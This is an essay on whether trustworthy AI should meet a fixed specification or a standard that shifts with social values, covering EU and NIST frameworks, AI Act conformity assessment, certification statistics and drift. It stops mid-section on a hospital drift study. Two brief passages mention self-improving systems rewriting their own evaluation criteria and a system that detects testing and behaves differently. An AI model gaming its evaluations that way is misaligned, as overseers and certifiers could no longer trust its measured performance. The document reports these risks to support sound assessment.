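# Trustworthy AI: a Fixed Specification or a Standard That Changes with Social Values

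## What trustworthiness means and where the two positions disagree

Governments, standards bodies and researchers use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Calling a system trustworthy means judging it against a standard, the whole set of requirements, written or unwritten, that it ought to meet. These usually include accuracy, but also fair treatment of different groups, protection of private data, and a way to find out how the system reached a decision.

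People disagree about whether the standard for trustworthy AI should stay fixed. Some think the responsible bodies should write it down as a specification precise enough to test systems against, and then hold developers to it. Others reply that a society's views about what AI should do change, so a specification written in one decade will lead people to misjudge the next decade's systems unless someone keeps revising it. How much these positions conflict depends on what trustworthiness is and which kind of change each side has in mind.

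### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude in which one person relies on another, or on a thing, and is vulnerable if the reliance turns out badly. A person or thing is trustworthy when others have good grounds for trusting it. Mark Ryan, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, notes in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that either can exist without the other. For example, people may trust a skilful liar and suspect an honest stranger.

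AI researchers do not always follow this usage. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that some scholars use the word for an objective attribute of a system and others for users' impression of it. If trustworthiness were only an impression, it would change whenever the public mood did, and the two positions would have nothing to disagree about. Their disagreement is about the objective sense, which *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) describes as the properties that justify reliance. Using this sense does not settle the question in favor of a fixed specification, because which properties justify reliance may itself depend on what the people who rely on the system value.

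Trustworthiness also differs from reliability. A lending program can work without a fault for years while turning down applicants from one neighbourhood. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats reliability, meaning correct functioning over time, as the engineering core of trustworthiness, to which European policy and the related standards add transparency, accountability, privacy, human oversight and more.

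Trust is also specific to a task. Ryan writes it as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", and gives the example of an honest friend who promises to climb Everest and fully intends to, but is physically unable. One could trust this friend with a secret but not with the climb. Likewise, a program that finds tumours in scans may deserve a radiologist's trust for that task but nobody's trust for choosing a treatment. Who A is matters as much as what X is, because a radiologist can check the program's answer against the image, while a patient reading the same answer at home cannot. Ryan also observes that people who never choose to delegate anything to AI are still vulnerable to it.

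A standard can depend on context without changing over time, and the two positions disagree only about change over time. Two hospitals in different countries might need different requirements on the same day, and each might keep its own requirements for thirty years. A specification can allow for such differences by naming the task and the users for which it holds.

### How policy turned the idea into lists

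Policymakers needed something more definite than "good grounds for trust", so they wrote lists. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, set out three general conditions, that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and seven requirements under them. A first draft had received more than 500 comments. After publication, organisations tested an accompanying checklist in the second half of 2019, and the group issued the final version in July 2020 for developers and deployers to apply to their own systems.

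The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published for voluntary use. Its list also has seven entries, which NIST calls characteristics. The two lists overlap a good deal, but their entries correspond only roughly.

| European Commission: requirements | NIST: nearest characteristics |
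|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic |
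| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic |

Neither list is yet a specification. To test whether a system is fair, an assessor also needs a measure of fairness, a threshold on that measure and a population to measure it in. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that explains the characteristics, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and adds that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, which can then affect fairness. An analysis may show how large such a trade-off is, but on NIST's view, how to resolve it depends on the values at play. The seven headings might therefore stay the same for decades while the measures, the thresholds and the way trade-offs are resolved all change, and with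 them whether a given system passes. Anyone who says that "the standard" should stay fixed has to specify whether they mean the headings or the criteria used to apply them.

The philosophers Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) raise a more basic objection in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*. They grant that fairness, accountability and transparency are worth having, but argue that those who list such criteria "have failed to explain" why a system that satisfies them is thereby worthy of trust. They think the list should follow from an analysis of trustworthiness. Their own analysis covers systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, such as a loan. They hold that such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task and responsive to the morally important facts of the situation, and if there is public evidence of both. They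 designed this account to avoid two failures they see in earlier work, which either reserved trustworthiness for full moral agents or reduced it to mere reliability.

The complaint matters to the question of change because, without knowing why an item is on the list, nobody can say whether a shift in opinion has made it obsolete or only unpopular. An analysis like Purves and colleagues' would also allow a mixed answer, in which competence, responsiveness and evidence are the permanent test of trustworthiness, while views about which facts are morally important change.

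Mehrotra and colleagues began with 241 conference papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and studied 43 of them closely. They concluded that the papers emphasize technical attributes at the expense of social and ethical ones, and that trustworthiness is a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". The evidence for the first conclusion is weakened by their deliberate exclusion of papers that discuss the concept without measuring it, since papers about measurement tend to focus on what engineers can measure. The second is harder to discount because whoever picks the metric and the threshold also decides whose expectations count.

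Ryan would stop using the language of trust for AI altogether. On this view, a trusted party must act from goodwill or from a commitment for which others can hold it responsible, and AI has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility. People can therefore rely on AI but not trust it, and calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. *Trust in Medical AI* offers one reply by distinguishing trust among humans from trust between humans and AI, though both involve reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability. The disagreement matters little here, because a reader who agrees with Ryan can replace "trustworthy" with "fit to rely on" and will still have to ask what makes a system fit and whether the answer should be allowed to change.

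### The moving target

Both positions can begin from the same definition. A technical specification from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, quoted in *Update Opacity*, defines trustworthiness as the ability "to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Those expectations can change, but verification needs a stated requirement that stays fixed long enough for someone to check it.

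In *Trustworthy AI*, a long review for people who build AI products, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) argue that the standard for trustworthiness changes. They call establishing trustworthiness "a dynamic procedure" and reject the idea of a "static bar" that some particular solution can clear. Over the preceding decade, they write, research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool a model, made people more concerned about robustness to such attacks, and the use of AI where lives are at stake made the demand for accountability stricter. They conclude that advances in research, new forms of product and "the changing perspectives of society" mean people must continually reformulate both what trustworthiness requires and how to achieve it.

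Their practical proposal is a workflow they call TrustAIOps. The name comes from DevOps, the practice of continuously releasing and improving software, and from MLOps, which extends DevOps to machine learning by adding data preparation and model training and validation. TrustAIOps applies the requirements of trustworthiness to that entire cycle. Researchers, software engineers, safety engineers and lawyers work closely together and follow the same principles. The team keeps careful records of its data, code, models, configurations and manuals so that others can audit and reproduce the system. Feedback loops connect five stages (data, algorithm, development, deployment and management), so that what the team learns at one stage improves the others.

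Suppose a lender finds that its model misjudges applicants from a region where it has just begun to do business. Under TrustAIOps, the finding goes back to the people who handle the data, who collect more from that region. Others then retrain the model, document the change and release the new version. These steps improve the system without changing the requirement it has to meet. The principles are also supposed to be "unified" across the industry, which suggests stability. Li and colleagues encourage companies to help draft standards and regulations, but the workflow has no step for deciding that a principle was wrong or is out of date.

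The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. People never wanted AI that attackers could fool, but they had to learn that this was possible. Stricter accountability where lives are at stake may show only that AI had moved into riskier work, for which most people would always have wanted it. Of the three drivers, only society's changing perspectives would require a standard to change even if knowledge and technology stayed the same, and the passage gives no example of that driver.

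A similar gap appears in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, a paper on AI agents that write code. It reports that developers' default trust in AI systems varies with their experience, role and values, and infers that nobody can establish trustworthiness "once and for all". But differences between developers at one time don't show that the standard for trustworthiness changes over time. They support the need to adjust each person's trust to the system, which is possible with a fixed standard.

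### The fixed specification

In its strongest form, the opposing position holds that people should state in advance what they require of a system, test the system against those requirements, and hold the developer to the result. This does not assume that morality never changes. With a written specification, the developer knows what to build, the assessor knows what to look for, and a person whom the system harms can point to the requirement that the developer failed to meet. Without one, a system can still disappoint people, but it is hard to say which requirement it has failed. A certificate, in which an assessor states that a named system met a named specification, makes sense only if the specification was written before the test.

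This view is common in engineering. NIST, following an ISO standard, defines validation as confirmation by "objective evidence" that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) similarly describes trustworthiness in AI as resting on evidence about a system's stated requirements. Ryan objects to the word "trustworthiness" but partly supports the idea, insisting that manufacturers answer for what their systems do even when those systems learn and act in ways that nobody designed. It is easier to make a company answer for something if the company knew beforehand what it would be responsible for.

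Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes the idea further than most engineers would by using trustworthiness to define an AI system's identity. Developers routinely retrain AI systems, which raises the question of whether a retrained system is still the same system. For Ferrario, two AI systems of a given kind are identical, as systems of that kind, if and only if they perform the same technical function (such as predicting credit risk), adhere to the same criteria of trustworthiness, and maintain compatible levels of trustworthiness. By this criterion, a system remains the same system through any amount of retraining as long as it continues to meet its "trustworthiness profile", the set of capabilities it has to maintain.

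Oddly, the theory seems to imply that if a society rewrites the profile, a new system replaces the old one, even if the code has not changed. Ferrario is writing metaphysics rather than a rule for certification, and stresses that the profile depends on the social and technical setting in which people design and use the system. Still, a defender of the fixed specification could readily accept this consequence and say that people who want something else from a system should write a new specification and start the assessment again.

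### The system, the setting and the standard

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "change". Suppose the specification for the program that looks for tumours in scans requires it to find at least 90 in every 100. If the developer retrains the program after a year, the system has changed, and nobody knows whether it still finds 90. If the hospital instead buys a new scanner whose images look unlike the ones in the training data, the setting has changed, and the program's performance may have changed too. In either case, an assessor can find out by testing the program again against the same requirement.

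Now suppose that neither the program nor the scanner changes. The program finds 95 of every 100 tumours in men and 85 of every 100 in women. If there are equal numbers of tumours in men and women, it finds 90 of every 100 overall, exactly as required. Nobody minded the difference when the hospital bought the program, but over the years doctors and patients come to regard it as unacceptable. The program would still pass a re-test every morning. The standard has changed, and only revision, a change to the specification itself, can take account of that.

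Confusing the two remedies leads to opposite mistakes. Assessors who only re-test when the standard has changed will keep passing systems that people no longer accept. If they instead revise the standard when the system has got worse, they can turn a failure into a pass, for example by lowering a requirement from 90 to 84. This second danger grows as AI systems begin to modify themselves. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey systems that revise their own prompts, memories and tools, and sometimes the mechanism that produces the revisions. They warn that if this mechanism can also rewrite the evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures rather than better performance. They hold that any revision of the requirements on a system's behaviour needs authorisation.

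Much of the literature does not separate changes in AI systems from changes in the standards used to judge them. Li and colleagues draw a single conclusion from changes in research, products and society's perspectives. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) starts from the premise that "rigid, universal rules" cannot capture trustworthiness, and introduces TrustGen, a set of tests for models that generate text and images. The paper describes TrustGen as evolving alongside the models and as a framework that "continuously adapts to evolving ethical standards". Changes in the models are a reason to write new test questions, but changes in ethical standards are a reason to change which answers count as right. If both the questions and the accepted answers change between one year's results and the next, a reader cannot tell whether a model's score fell because the model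 got worse or because the scoring got stricter. NIST also groups the two kinds of change together when it expects tolerance of risk to change "as AI systems, policies, and norms evolve".

Yet NIST also provides a clear example of revision. According to the notice at the top of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) on the agency's website, the White House told NIST in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove the references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction made sense without any change in how AI systems behaved, and NIST could not have carried it out by re-testing them.

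A specification can need revision even when nobody's values have changed. When researchers discover a new kind of attack, a specification that omits it needs another clause. People already wanted a system that attackers could not fool, but the specification did not cover this in enough detail. A defender of the fixed specification can accept such corrections, much as a legislature repairs a badly drafted statute, and can accept re-testing as often as anyone likes. The defender objects only to rewriting the specification continually because society has come to value different things. To justify that, the other side has to show that values change in ways that matter for AI and that the written requirements ought to follow them. Showing that models get retrained or that hospitals buy new scanners is not enough.

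## What a certificate against a fixed specification establishes

The main practical use of a fixed specification is certification. An assessor who certifies a system makes a weaker claim than one who calls it trustworthy. How much weaker depends on the choices people make in getting from the general requirement to the signed certificate.

### From a requirement to a certificate

The hospital in the earlier example requires its program to find tumours in scans reliably, but nobody can test that until someone chooses a measure. One measure is the share of tumours found, but a program could score perfectly on it by flagging every scan. The specification therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. Someone also has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed tumour, choose which patients' scans to use, and set thresholds,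 such as at least 90 of every 100 tumours found and at most 5 false alarms for every 100 healthy patients.

These choices are partly moral, because they determine which mistakes count and who suffers from them. An assessor who reports that the program passed has shown that it reached 90, but not that 90 was the right number. If people later decide that 90 is too low, the old certificate is still accurate, but it doesn't show whether the program meets the standard they now hold.

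Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on a draft of the European Union's AI law, that a test shows little unless the assessor draws the cases at random from a precisely described field of use. A trained model may handle several inputs correctly and fail on another that looks much like them. They compare it to a knife for cutting vegetables that cuts broccoli and ripe watermelons but fails on unripe melons and crooked cucumbers. "For cutting vegetables" is too vague a description to work out how often the knife will fail, but with "for preparing meals in private households in Europe", the tester at least knows where to look for samples. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company with a commercial interest in testing, but this doesn't affect the statistical argument.

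Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a company's sales depend on a known set of cases, information about those cases can influence training, and a good score no longer predicts performance on new ones. So even if the specification stays the same for years, assessors need new cases each time they apply it.

Given the results, the assessor certifies the system, refuses, or asks for more evidence. The certificate has to identify the system it applies to, which can be difficult. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a vendor that offers two border-control systems to two airports. Both recognise faces with the same models and passed the same tests of accuracy, robustness and safety, but one runs faster and costs more. Ferrario's criterion of identity compares systems by their function and the requirements they have to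 meet. If speed is one of those requirements, the faster system is a different one. If it isn't, evidence about either system can support a certificate for both. Ferrario argues that the European law contains no criterion that auditors could apply to such cases, and largely leaves them to the rules of particular sectors.

A certificate also needs an expiry date, or some other condition that ends it, since a system's performance can drift after the assessment.

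### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, a European Union regulation that entered into force in August 2024, puts these steps into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name, explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* how a system qualifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists areas such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, with an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only carry out a narrow procedural task. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that existing EU law requires an outside body to assess.

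The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. Most of these are too general to test against. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without naming a measure or a number. Nessler and colleagues criticised the draft for requiring a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. But a single number in the statute would have worked badly, because an error rate that people tolerate in a program for sorting job applications could be intolerable in a heart monitor.

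The Act relies instead on harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards organisations. If a provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) follows these standards, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements. Any thresholds in the standards can change without an amendment to the Act.

Who carries out the assessment depends on the kind of system. Some assessments need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The table summarises the rules in the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, with the dates now in force.

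| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest validity of a notified body's certificate | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications and chooses to assess the system itself | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as education and employment | The provider | No such certificate | 2 December 2027 |
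| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | Five years | 2 August 2028 |

For most uses in Annex III, the company that built the system also assesses whether it complies with the Act. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and checks its own technical documentation against the requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can complete these checks without an outside assessor.

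A notified body goes further, examining both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system, according to the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*. Where relevant, it has full access to the training and test data. It can require more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may inspect the trained model only when all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the provider and the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. Afterwards it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

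Whichever procedure applies, the provider affixes the CE marking to declare that the product meets EU requirements. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. A buyer who doesn't know about the number could easily mistake a company's assessment of its own product for an independent one.

The European Commission's text of *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to the four or five years shown in the table. The notified body can extend it for further periods of up to the same length, each time after a re-assessment. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Article 44 sets no time limit on a provider's assessment of its own system, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment under either procedure.

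Providers do not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

The new dates also determine which systems are exempt. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and this exemption covers new units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a recruitment program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever assessing it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even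 if their design hasn't changed.

### Certifying a product and certifying an organisation

A notified body under Annex VII examines an organisation's procedures as well as its product. Other certificates cover the procedures alone. The best-known for AI is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A management system is a set of policies and routines that determines who is responsible for an AI project, how staff assess its risks, what they record and how they correct mistakes. The auditor checks whether the organisation has such routines and follows them.

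Suppose two lenders hold this certificate. Both assess the risks of their credit models, keep records and investigate complaints. One has a model that predicts defaults well, and the other has a mediocre model whose faults its staff have carefully documented. Both lenders deserve to be certified, but a loan applicant cannot learn from the certificates which model is better. Good procedures make a good model more likely, but the auditor has not investigated how much more likely.

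In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten AI governance schemes by studying their public documents. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle, but gave it the lowest rating for evidence of impact. They write that a system could satisfy this standard, pass the EU's assessment and follow NIST's framework without measurably benefiting anyone who uses it. They concede that most of these schemes had other purposes, such as managing risk.

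Certifying the organisation has an advantage when products change often. A certificate for a credit model applies to a particular version, which the developer may replace within weeks, while the lender's procedures for checking new versions can stay the same. But someone who wants to know whether the current version treats applicants fairly still needs evidence about that version.

### How much a test can show

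Even a well-designed product test leaves some uncertainty, which an assessor can quantify with statistics. Suppose a specification requires a system to fail in fewer than 1% of cases, and the assessor wants 95% confidence before certifying it. The simplest test is to run the system on a random sample of cases and certify it only if it never fails.

If a system fails each case independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants a system that fails 1% of the time to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. The smallest such *n* is 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495.

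The test can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the limit, has a probability of 0.998²⁹⁹, or about 55%, of getting through 299 cases without a failure, so the assessor would refuse it almost half the time. Allowing one failure and raising the number of cases to 473 keeps the same 95% confidence and gives the good system a better chance of passing.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: no failures in 299 cases | Chance of passing: at most one failure in 473 cases |
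|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

When an assessor refuses a certificate, the evidence was not good enough to rule out that the system breaks the limit, but the system may still be within it. For a certified system, 95% confidence means that a system at or over the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the certified system has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on how many of the systems people submit are bad.

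The number of test cases needed soon becomes impractical when failures must be rare. If the limit is one failure in a million cases, then by the same reasoning assessors need about three million cases without a failure. When a rare failure could be catastrophic, they will usually need other evidence too, such as an analysis of the system's design or of the safeguards around it.

The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble ordinary use. Testing on 299 scans from one machine and one group of patients provides little evidence of how the system performs on other machines and patients. A system that can detect testing may also behave differently during it, which would make the result unrepresentative.

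### Conformance as a failure rate

In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), deVadoss uses these statistics to define conformance as a failure rate below a stated limit, under a declared mix of conditions, at a stated level of confidence, until an expiry date. People usually speak of conformance as a property that a system either has or lacks. The definition applies to one exact configuration of the model, prompts, tools and memory, and the claim of conformance lapses if any of these changes. The definition also includes a fallback, such as a human decision-maker, that takes over when monitoring raises an alarm or the claim expires.

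The declared mix matters because a system's overall failure rate is an average over different kinds of case. A program that fails on 0.5% of adults' scans and 8% of children's will fail on about 0.9% of all scans at a hospital where 5% of the patients are children, which meets a 1% limit. Where 20% are children, it will fail on 2%, so a certificate that gives the 1% limit without stating the mix would be false there.

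The company that wants the certificate also has a reason to declare an easy mix. DeVadoss studied this with simulations, and none of the paper's numerical evidence comes from a real AI system. In 500 simulated settings, the limit was a 5% failure rate and companies could declare any mix. When the true failure rate was over the limit, a company that declared the mix honestly obtained a certificate about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 46% for one that chose its declaration in its own interest. DeVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the cases the system later handles. A sufficiently heavy penalty brought the rate of undeserved certificates back to about 0.2%, though some companies still skewed their declarations slightly. The penalty works only if someone independent can observe how customers use the system.

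An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. In another simulation, a system failed in 15% of cases from a group that made up 1% of the total, and in 2% of all other cases. An audit of 400 random cases certified it against the 5% limit about 85% of the time, because only about four of the cases came from the group. DeVadoss calculates that a guarantee for the group needs 312 cases from it, which means auditing 31,200 cases if the assessor samples everyone at random. An assessor who can identify the group's members beforehand needs only those 312. Either way, somebody has to make a value judgment in advance about which groups deserve their own guarantee.

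DeVadoss contrasts this definition with the AI Act, and objects that the Act does not establish at what confidence a claim of conformity holds or for how long. The objection about time is too strong, because Article 44 limits notified bodies' certificates to four or five years, but it is fair for the many systems that providers assess themselves. The objection about confidence is more serious. A notified body can certify an accurate system without stating how likely a less accurate one would have been to pass the same tests, and a buyer needs to know this to judge how much to rely on the certificate.

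The definition has its own limits. deVadoss's model treats every failure as equally harmful, so a mistaken refusal of treatment counts no more than a spelling error, although deVadoss notes that one could add weights for severity. Counting failures also requires agreement on what a failure is. That is fairly easy for a missed tumour, but people may disagree about whether a loan decision was unfair.

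### Certificates as market signals

A certificate informs the people who rely on a system, and it may also change which systems companies build. The economist George Akerlof explained the underlying problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but the buyer does not. If half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. At that price the owners of good cars prefer to keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers lower their offers further. Good cars can disappear from the market even though some buyers would pay what they are worth.

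Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI has the same problem. A company that spends money on safety teams and testing describes its product in much the same words as one that spends nothing, so buyers discount both descriptions. Investors seem to have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 73% of 56 venture-capital investors and staff expected responsible AI to pay off financially, but only 14% thought they were good at assessing the risks. Publishing more information does not necessarily help, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and lawyers, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that disadvantage.

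As a remedy, they propose certification by independent bodies with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. It would have several tiers, and the higher ones would require evidence that a system benefits people in actual use. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data, which became nearly compulsory once large customers refused to buy without it. The case is plausible, but it relies on analogies with other industries, and they have not tested whether buyers would pay more for certified AI.

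A certificate can also attract bad companies. If the certifying body checks applicants only lightly, they can get the certificate as easily as good companies can. They may also have more to gain from it, because companies that customers already trust need it less. Buyers who never look up the specification behind the certificate will not notice how little the body checked.

Stricter testing reduces this danger but does not remove it, as the test with 299 cases shows. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 900 fail 0.2% of the time and 100 fail 1% of the time. About 495 of the better systems and 5 of the worse ones pass, so only 1% of the certificates go to systems that break the limit. Now suppose the certificate mainly attracts developers with something to hide, and the proportions are reversed. About 55 of the better systems and 45 of the worse ones pass. The specification, the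 test and the confidence level are unchanged, but nearly half of the certificates now go to systems that break the limit.

Compulsory assessment, as under the AI Act, largely solves the problem of who applies, because developers of good systems cannot opt out. But when every product carries the same CE marking, buyers cannot use it to choose between them, and a company gains nothing from exceeding the minimum. This is why Papakonstantinou and colleagues want tiers above the legal requirements. They also expect certifying bodies to revise each tier's threshold regularly, as ways of measuring benefit improve. Buyers comparing certificates from different years would then have to check which thresholds each system had met.

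## Why a certificate goes out of date while the standard stands still

A certificate describes how a system performed when the assessor tested it, but people rely on it for months or years afterwards. A hospital that buys a certified program in March assumes in November that the program still meets the specification. That assumption can become false even if nobody has changed their mind about what the program should do. The usual reason is drift, a change in performance after the assessment caused by new data, new users or new surroundings.

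### The same model with different requests

Suppose an assessor certifies a customer-service program against a limit of one failure in every 100 requests. The program fails on 0.5% of routine requests and 5% of hard ones. At the time of the test 10% of requests are hard, so the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%,

which is within the limit. A year later, customers have learned to solve the simple problems themselves, and 30% of the requests that reach the program are hard. The rate is now

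0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.85%,

nearly twice the limit. The developer hasn't touched the model, and it handles each kind of request exactly as well as before. The margin was thin from the start, since the rate passes 1% as soon as hard requests make up more than about 11% of the total. Running the test again on the original cases would not reveal the problem, because only 10% of those cases are hard. The assessor needs a fresh sample of what customers now ask.

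A model can also get worse at a particular kind of case because the world no longer matches the data it learned from. Researchers call any such mismatch dataset shift. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives several medical examples. A hospital replaces its records software, and the same facts about a patient reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people move into a poor neighbourhood and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more people ask their doctors about it. Participants in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported problems of this kind, and new treatment guidelines or a different laboratory machine can be enough to cause them.

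The grocery-delivery company Instacart used a model to predict whether a particular shop would have a particular product in stock. In March 2020, customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitizer and eggs, and the model's accuracy, by the company's measure, fell abruptly from 93% to 61%, as Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. Engineers retrained the model on at most ten days of recent data instead of several weeks, updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted its settings. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%. Throughout this period, customers wanted the same information about whether products were in stock.

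The property company Zillow is a less clear case. It used an algorithm to value homes that it bought and resold. In November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close this business, and wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, attribute the loss to model drift, which the company detected too late after failing to adjust the algorithm to a changing market. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said instead that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. If Barton is right, the model may never have been good enough, and Zillow needed a harder test at the start more than a later one. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the model's errors grew over time, which the write-down does not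 show.

### What assessors find difficult

Brecker and colleagues use Instacart and Zillow as illustrations, but their evidence comes from 25 interviews with 26 experts: 14 technical staff, 4 assessors and 8 researchers, most of them in Europe. They sort changes in AI systems by origin. Some are accidental, such as when the world changes or a hidden flaw in the data is discovered. Some come from updates, such as retraining on new data. Others happen by design, because a self-learning system adjusts itself during use. From the interviews they derive eight implications for assessment.

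| Stage | Difficulty for assessors | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the system | Telling wanted changes from unwanted ones | Retraining on new data can make a model less accurate |
| Testing the system | Anticipating changes in the outside world | Data about future customers do not exist yet |
| Testing the system | Seeing what a system has learned | A model may have come to rely on the lighting |
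| Deciding on the certificate | Finding rare cases before they cause harm | A program that used step counts to detect illness failed on a patient with a rare condition |
| Deciding on the certificate | Preventing human bias from returning | A face-recognition system that keeps learning from mostly white people may become better at recognising them than others |
| Deciding on the certificate | Applying a result to another region or organisation | A translation model may miss local idioms |
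| Keeping the certificate valid | Allowing for changes in users and surroundings | A model that predicted a bakery's sales perfectly three years ago is probably wrong today |
| Keeping the certificate valid | Assessing systems that are meant to keep changing | Each round of learning may call for a new assessment of the whole system |

Not all of these certificates went out of date. The program that counted steps would also have failed on the patient with the rare condition on the day of the assessment, if anyone had included such a patient, so its certificate rested on incomplete evidence from the beginning. A translation model that misses the idioms of a new region still works as well as it did when it was certified, but its owner has started using it for something the assessor never tested.

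Brecker and colleagues conclude that assessors should decide how long each AI system's certificate is valid according to how quickly the system's inputs change and how much harm a change could do, rather than give every system the same fixed period, such as three years. They object especially to the rule that a certificate holds as long as nobody has substantially changed the system. Under that rule, the customer-service program would keep its certificate at a failure rate of 1.85%. The EU's AI Act requires a notified body to act on a failure that it finds, but this requirement does not cover failures that go undetected.

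The interviews also suggest that assessment can make drift worse. Some organisations avoid retraining their models because they fear unwanted changes and cannot afford to re-assess the whole system each time. A model that never changes is easier to certify, but it gradually becomes outdated. Brecker and colleagues complain that such static systems reach the market while self-learning ones, which might have adapted, often do not.

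The interviews took place between August and November 2022, before companies widely used agents built on language models. The experts mostly described systems that staff retrained by hand. An agent can also change when someone edits its instructions or connects it to a new tool, or when it stores a new memory, so systems can probably change in more ways now than the experts had in mind. Interviews also cannot show how often such changes cause a certified system to fail.

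### Measured drift in hospitals

Measurements of systems in use provide more direct evidence. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had met their acceptance criteria before deployment, and nobody changed their models, input definitions or action thresholds during the study.

Kopanitsa used two main measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a system assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The second, the calibration slope, compares the predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs. The ideal value is 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

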